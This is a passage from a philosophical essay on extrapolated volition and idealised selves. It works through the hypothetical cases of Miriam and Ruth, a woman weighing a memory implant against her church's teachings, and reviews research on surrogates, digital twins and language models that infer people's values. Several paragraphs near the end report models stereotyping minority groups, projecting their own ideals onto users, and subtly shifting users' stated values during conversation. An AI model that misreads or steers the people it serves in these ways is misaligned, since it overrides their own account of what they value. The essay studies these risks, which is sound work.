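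What remains may also be something other than an ideal. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers had paid little attention to the lingering effects of religion's more negative features. A woman who no longer believes in hell but still shudders at the thought of an implant may have kept only the fear. If she would be glad to lose the shudder, the ideal-self clause would weaken it.

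### Whom one grows up with

The fourth part of the formula, "had grown up farther together", also affects whether Miriam's ideal survives, since the company people keep helps sustain many of their ideals. The machine must therefore choose her company as well as the order of corrections.

Yudkowsky wanted this part to capture the social forces that make people nicer. The machine may leave out influences that people would not want to count, such as whatever would make the most appealing trash-talk television. He plainly means growing up with everyone, and describes his own better self as someone who had grown up farther "with you all". The cautious al-Qaeda programmers would advise him to include the whole world, since they could not expect him to accept a rule that included only Muslims.

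That answer is natural for a proposal about humanity, but much less neutral for one woman in a small church. Suppose the machine has found that God gave no command, and Miriam values contentment for its own sake. If fifty more years among neighbours who share her contentment deepen it from −5 to −6, the ideal-self step gives 1.5 + 8 − 12 = −2.5, and she refuses. If fifty years among people of every kind reduce it to −3, the total is 1.5 + 8 − 6 = +3.5, and she accepts. She endorses the same things in both futures, and the order of correction makes no difference.

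The fading of religious residue fits the idea that the people around us sustain our ideals, although people who leave a religion also give up its teaching and habits. Gayman reports that young people who grew up without religion and then joined a religious group stressed security even more than those who had always belonged. Philip Schwadel, the sociologist who led the study, could not tell whether the groups had taught them to value security or had attracted people who already did.

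One reason to model Miriam in her church is that she wants to be there. A model in which she spends fifty years among strangers would no more represent her life than one in which she spends them in Yudkowsky's padded cell. If her ideal is to yield to her community, as it is for the Amish, a model without the community also leaves out most of what her ideal is about.

The case against growing up only among one's own group is that it can preserve a person's mistakes. Fred comes from remote islands where people believe in celestial beings, and he would probably not have learned that these beings are a myth if he had grown up only among his neighbours. A persecuting sect would also welcome the idea that each member's better self grows up only among other members.

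The formula improves everyone together, which helps a little. If Miriam's belief is false, her neighbours would learn that too, and she would be growing up in a church whose members all knew it. Some would leave, and others might go on meeting for the sake of the plain life. Asking whether she could stay content among those who remained is better than asking whether she would be content among people who were still mistaken. But it adds a great deal of spread, because the machine would have to predict what a whole congregation would do.

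The machine could also ask Miriam whose influence she would want to count. Her answer would depend on the company she has kept so far, and she might answer differently if she had spent fifty years elsewhere.

### When idealised selves disagree

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines difficulties of this kind for a view he calls idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation, such as gaining full information. Carlsmith was drawn to the view for years but came to doubt that it can supply an authoritative standard.

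He first observes that humans don't have a slot in their minds where their values are written down. If they did, a machine could read it, and idealisation would only help them get what they already valued. Since people are what he calls a "jumbled, interconnected mess", idealisation has to produce the values it was supposed to find. Different processes, or the same steps in a different order, may produce different values. For example, reading a certain book before having a certain experience could lead someone to different values than reading it afterwards.

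One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and wonders whether his ideal self has read it. He would call the book brainwashing before reading it and an insight afterwards. Ruth would face the same problem if a year with perfect memory reliably made people think that forgetting had been a kind of blindness. She would know in advance what she would come to think, but not whether to count that opinion.

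Carlsmith considers three ways to pick the right process and finds trouble with each:

- The facts might pick it. But if facts alone cannot tell a person what to value, they can hardly tell her which process for working out her values is the right one.
- The person's present attitudes might pick it. Yudkowsky's ideal-self clause belongs here, since it appeals to the people we wish we were. But her wishes about herself may conflict, and the approach treats them as beyond criticism while it judges everything else by them.
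- Her idealised attitudes might pick it. But that is either circular or too easy to satisfy, since a person whom someone had brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

The objection about brainwashing also applies to Yudkowsky's steady state. If further rounds change nothing, the improved person agrees with herself, but the person she started as may still have had no reason to end up there. A Miriam who accepts the implant and a Miriam who refuses it could each be steady in this sense.

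A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay suggested making the corrections in small steps, with the self at each step approving the next, so that nobody has to trust a remote self directly. Carlsmith thought this reasonable. But the reader admitted that the method quickly loses its value after the most obvious corrections, and that even the early steps may change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

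Carlsmith concludes that when a person's idealised selves disagree, she cannot simply discover which is right about her values. She has to choose, and her choice partly makes her who she is. She may treat the selves as advisers and defer to some of them, but none has authority over her unless she gives it. He thinks this is true even if all the selves agree. A friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be a villain, and Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and the parts of himself that led to it.

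Some choices would still be mistakes, such as Carlsmith spending his resources on eating bricks, which hardly any version of him would want to do. The versions of Miriam who accept the implant and those who refuse it all love the boy, and none would take it out of curiosity alone. A machine could act on those points of agreement without settling whether she should have the implant.

A choice governed by no further standard may seem arbitrary, like picking one of two identical tins from a shelf. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out reply, but he thinks such choices differ from mere picking at least because the person is not indifferent. Miriam certainly would not be.

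His argument also leaves plenty to discover. Whether God gave a command about implants and whether the implant would help her son are questions of fact, and no choice of Miriam's can change the answers. She still has to decide how much her limits matter to her if nobody gave them to her. She may never have considered this, because she has always believed that somebody did.

Yudkowsky comes close to this view in places. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a grand unifying theory of morality to be found, so people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". He worried that if people habitually consulted their extrapolated selves, those selves would one day reply that they knew no other method. In Miriam's case, a machine might get −0.5 if she still stood behind her contentment and +7 if she did not, without being able to predict which. His rule of leaving options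 open suggests that the machine should leave the implant out and wait for her to decide.

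## Who decides what a person wishes to be

Miriam's case was easy to calculate because it came with a list of her reasons, their weights and whether she endorsed each one. Nobody has such a list for a real person. A person or machine has to work out from what a woman says and does which of her wishes belong to the person she hopes to be. Whoever does this may fill gaps in the evidence with their own ideals, and the ideal-self clause would then move her closer to what they wish she were.

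### What observers see deep down

Psychologists have studied a closely related judgement, about a person's "true self". In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman use the term for the features that people think make someone who she really is, as opposed to superficial ones. The true self can differ from the ideal self, since a man can believe that he is lazy deep down and wish he were not. But in both cases an observer treats some of a person's desires as more truly hers than the rest.

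Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people where changes in others came from. In their first study, 130 participants read, for example, about a deadbeat father who became a loving one, or the reverse. They could attribute the change to the father's true self, to his "surface self" (what he had learned from society or other people) or to neither. They attributed changes for the better to the true self more often than changes for the worse. The second study, with 201 participants, used changes that liberals and conservatives value differently, such as an atheist becoming religious or a sexist becoming an egalitarian. Participants rated how far each change brought out something that had always been deep within the person.

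Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Their participants attributed an average of 2.72 out of four good changes to the true self, and 2.14 out of four bad ones. In the political study, where the effect was much larger than in the original, the average ratings on a nine-point scale were:

| Observers | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
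|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

All the participants read the same descriptions, so the difference came from the observers. They also saw somewhat more of the true self in changes they thought fitted social norms, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.30 in the political study. An outsider who finds plain living odd would therefore be somewhat more likely to attribute Ruth's refusal to her church's teaching rather than to her true self.

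The belief in a good true self does not seem to be uniquely Western. Strohminger and colleagues cite research in which people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia also held it. Hindu Indians and Buddhist Tibetans considered moral traits more central to a person than any other psychological trait, even though the Tibetans' religion denies that there is a self. But observers who agree that people are good deep down can still disagree about Ruth if they disagree about whether refusing is good. Strohminger and colleagues predict that people in cultures with different moral views will make correspondingly different judgements about the true self.

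Ruth's call to the clinic shows how this could work. A reader who favours enhancement might say that the real Ruth, who is curious and hates letting people down, had at last got past a fear. A deacon of her church might say that a faithful woman was tired and ashamed and gave in to temptation. If she cancels the appointment, the enthusiast thinks the fear has come back and the deacon thinks she has come to her senses. Each can fit almost anything she does into his account, probably without noticing that he is adding something of his own.

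Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one, because it depends on the observer's values and people believe in it despite all the evidence. *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method* interprets this subjectivity as most likely meaning that a person's idea of her true self depends on outside factors such as culture and biology. Yudkowsky's clause allows for such influences because it appeals to a person's own standards, wherever she got them. The problem for the clause is dependence on somebody else's standards, which the political study measured.

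Perhaps the participants projected only because the descriptions, at a few lines long, gave them so little to go on. People who know someone well have more to go on, and medical researchers have tested how well they use it. When a patient cannot speak for herself, doctors often ask a relative to decide as she would have wanted. Researchers test such surrogates by comparing their predictions with patients' own choices in hypothetical scenarios. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 of these studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. A review cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time, and that discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not significantly help.

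Some of the error looks like projection. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners' decisions. They expected their partners to choose much as they themselves did. This is partly reasonable, because couples tend to be alike. But *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that even surrogates who sincerely want to respect a partner's wishes cannot entirely set aside their own.

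### Wishing for the approved thing

Asking Ruth may not settle what she wishes to be, because people can report a wish about their wishes without having one. The psychologist Keith Stanovich discusses a smoker who would prefer to prefer not to smoke. That preference can compete with the craving and sometimes overcome it. Another smoker may say the same words only because he thinks he should disapprove of smoking, without having any preference that competes with the craving.

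One suggestion for telling the two apart is to ask whether smoking is in fact bad, and whether people who disapprove of it do better. This works fairly well for smoking, because most people agree that lung cancer is bad. For a memory implant, the answer would again depend on the reader's values, since nobody can say whether Ruth would do better without the implant until they have decided what counts as doing well.

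We may be too quick to suspect members of strict churches, in particular, of professing wishes they don't have. Suppose Naomi tells every meeting of Ruth's church that she wishes she felt no pull towards the clinic, but would be happy to go on feeling it. She says it to be polite. Tom works in an office where most people have implants, and he says he wishes he were less squeamish about getting one. He may also be saying it only to be polite. A machine that discounted what Naomi said and believed Tom would have taken a side on enhancement.

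A real second-order wish should make some difference to how a person acts and feels when nobody is watching. Naomi probably has the wish she claims if she takes the long way home to avoid the clinic, or is relieved on days when she is less tempted, but probably not if she does such things only when other members can see her. This check is imperfect, because somebody who has repeated an approved sentence for thirty years may have come to mean it.

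### What the evidence could hide

People's actions can be as misleading as their words. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see online, frustrate second-order desires because they learn mainly from clicks and viewing time. Someone might stop at a video for twelve seconds because he enjoys such videos, because it caught his eye, because he hated it, or because his wife was talking to him. Ruth might open the clinic's web page out of longing, or to look up its address for a neighbour. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that such signals mostly reflect quick emotional reactions. Ruth's liking for a better memory would produce many of these signals, but her refusal would produce hardly any, because it consists mainly of things she doesn't do.

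Choices that require sacrifice are better evidence of a person's ideal, provided that the reader knows what the person would have lost by choosing otherwise. A young Amish woman who gives up driving to be baptised has shown something about her ideal. After baptism, leaving is much harder than staying, so forty years of obedience may add less evidence than they seem to. If Tom spends his savings on an implant but would have lost his job without one, the expense doesn't make his ideal any clearer.

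Regret over time seems harder to fake. Brown describes an experiment in which researchers let people set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. About 78% set such limits and kept them to the final weeks, with no reward for doing so, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. A refuser who asked the clinic to block her number would be doing something similar. But a person's choice can affect whether she later regrets it. A woman with the implant may feel no regret because the device has changed what she values, and one without it may feel none because her friends praise her every Sunday.

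Yudkowsky imagined a machine that reads Fred's mind directly. Existing devices infer much less. Brown discusses an Amazon wristband that predicts its wearer's emotions from tone of voice, and the philosopher Casey Doyle thinks it would be wrong for a wearer to announce that he is angry just because the band indicated it. Ruth's case raises a further difficulty that better scanners would not remove. A scan that showed excitement whenever she heard about the implant would confirm a desire she already admits. Frankfurt's two addicts might crave the drug equally and differ only in whether they take a side. If a scan showed Ruth straining to resist, somebody would still have to judge whether the strain came from conviction or from fear of the elders.

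### Machines that infer higher-order desires

Some systems already try to serve what people want on reflection. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people, while they scroll, whether they want more videos of a certain kind, and adjusts the feed accordingly. They tested it for ten days with 15 people, a tiny sample. Among those who had the full system, 49.3% of the videos in the feed were ones they wanted to see, against 20.3% among people who had to start every adjustment themselves. Barua and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the system imitating viewing behaviour on users' behalf to steer YouTube's algorithm, which people in the other group rarely had it do. People with the full system also refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, against 0.14 in the other group. If such a system misjudged Ruth's taste in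 videos, she could correct it by the next morning, but an operation would leave her less room for correction.

Other researchers build simulations of particular people, sometimes called digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a score of 1.0 meant that a simulation matched a person's answers as well as the person did when asked again two weeks later. On a general social survey, simulations built from interviews scored 0.83 and simulations that used only demographic facts scored 0.74, so demographic facts alone gave most of the accuracy. The score was 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices instead of stating opinions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model interviewed people and then predicted their answers to 25 dilemmas. It concludes that interviews bring out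 people's traits but not the policies by which they decide, and an identity-based refusal is closer to a policy than to a trait.

In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), models read interviews and came close to human experts at naming each person's top three values, but did worse at ranking them. Ruth's case depends on the ranking if she wants to be both plain and useful. The models were also scored against the experts' judgement, not the interviewees' own, so an error that the experts and the models shared would not have shown up.

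Tests with minority groups are less encouraging. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, asked four models to answer as members of 16 demographic groups. They also collected answers from 3,200 people, some speaking for their own group and others imitating a group they did not belong to. In 18 of 24 comparisons on what it is like to be a person with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues explain that online text rarely identifies its author's group, so text that mentions a group may well come from outsiders. They tested no religious group, and their models date from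 2023. But outsiders presumably write most of what is online about the Amish, so the same problem could be worse for them.

Models may also overlook religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) compares models' answers to everyday ethical questions with what people expected the answers to include. The models averaged 0.084 on a scale where 0 means that an answer leaves religion out and 1 means that it brings religion in. They were more likely to mention religion in connection with grief than with personal integrity or life's purpose, the subjects a religious ideal mostly concerns. A model that leaves religion out of its advice won't necessarily misread a believer, but it might explain Ruth's refusal in some other way, most obviously as fear.

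Telling a model someone's religion does not reliably help it predict their answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reports that, for Buddhists, a persona description raised one model's accuracy score from 0.347 to 0.360 and lowered another's from 0.409 to 0.383. Only 27 of the respondents were Buddhists, too few for either change to mean much. Models can also err towards stereotype. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulated conservatives opposed regulation more consistently than real ones. An over-consistent model of an Amish woman might refuse every device, including the chainsaw her district has just allowed, and so preserve refusals that are not hers.

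Some training methods could make projection worse. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025) includes a rubric for grading a model's guesses about what a user really wants. The rubric requires guesses to be plausible but gives the top score to a "brilliant, and entirely non-obvious deduction". A model could score well by guessing that Ruth refuses because she is afraid of outshining her sister, but it would score badly for guessing that she wants to be plain, as she has always said, even if that were right.

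A model may also project something like its own ideals onto users. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) had models choose between pairs of qualities, from a set of 32, for the self they would prefer. Moral qualities ranked first, a clear understanding of oneself next, and self-esteem last. Yazan did not test whether models apply this ranking to users. If they do, it might favor a humble person who refuses enhancement, but it might not favor a Catholic who leaves self-knowledge partly to God.

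Talking with someone to find out what they value can change their answer. The participants in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) discussed dilemmas with language models and answered questions about their values. Their priorities moved away from social and towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the scale, a small to medium effect, in the same direction for all three models. The shift had gone when the researchers measured again after a task without a model. So if a machine interviewed Ruth and assessed her straight afterwards, it might find her slightly more ambitious than she was before the interview.

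None of these experiments asked a model to work out the ideal of someone who refuses enhancement, and all of them concern what people value or choose now. Newer models may do better on every measure here, but there would still be no way to check their extrapolations, because nobody can ask a Ruth who has grown up for another fifty years whether the model was right about her.

### Telling a reading from a projection

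A faithful reading of Ruth should not depend on who reads her. The political study suggests a way to check this. Several readers who disagree about enhancement would each read the same record of her life, including her letters, her choices and what she says in private, and describe the woman she wishes to be. If the enthusiasts keep describing a frustrated scholar and the traditionalists a saint under temptation, the readers are supplying the ideal themselves.

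Agreement among the readers would be a good sign but not proof, because they could all miss the same thing, as models that all leave out religion would. It would help to remove every mention of the implant from Ruth's record, so that nobody could shape the description of her ideal to suit a conclusion. The readers would describe her ideal first, and only then learn what the decision was and predict her answer. They should read Tom's record by the same rules. A reader who finds hidden fear behind most refusals but never behind an acceptance is probably assuming the fear is there.

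Ruth should then judge the results. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people compared two charts of their values, one from a survey they had filled in and one from a model that had read their chats, without knowing which was which. The survey chart seemed more accurate to 75% of them, and the model's to 25%. Ruth could choose blind among the enthusiast's portrait, the deacon's, the machine's, and a stereotype based only on her age and church. If she couldn't tell the machine's portrait from the stereotype, the machine would have described people of her age and church rather than her in particular. *From Weights to Words* (2026) presents a method for putting a preference model's inferences into plain language that people can edit. With something like it, Ruth could delete a wrong line instead of rejecting the whole portrait.

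But her verdict cannot be final. She may prefer the most flattering portrait, and Fred would have rejected any portrait that mentioned his hatred. A fair rule would let the machine keep a line she rejects only if she came to accept it after seeing the evidence, as Fred might after reading a record of his own angry thoughts. Some lines could never meet that condition. If a reader would say that Ruth's plainness is fear deep down whatever she did or felt, no evidence could show him wrong, and his claim is evidence about him rather than Ruth.

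The machine should also be better than the stereotype at predicting choices it has not seen. The closest thing to a test of extrapolation is to wait. The machine could write down what it expects Ruth to think of the implant in ten years, seal the prediction and leave her alone until then, since acting on the prediction might make it come true. Doing this for a few thousand people would show how often its ten-year predictions are right. It would not test predictions over fifty years, and none of those people would have the faster mind that the formula gives the modelled Ruth.
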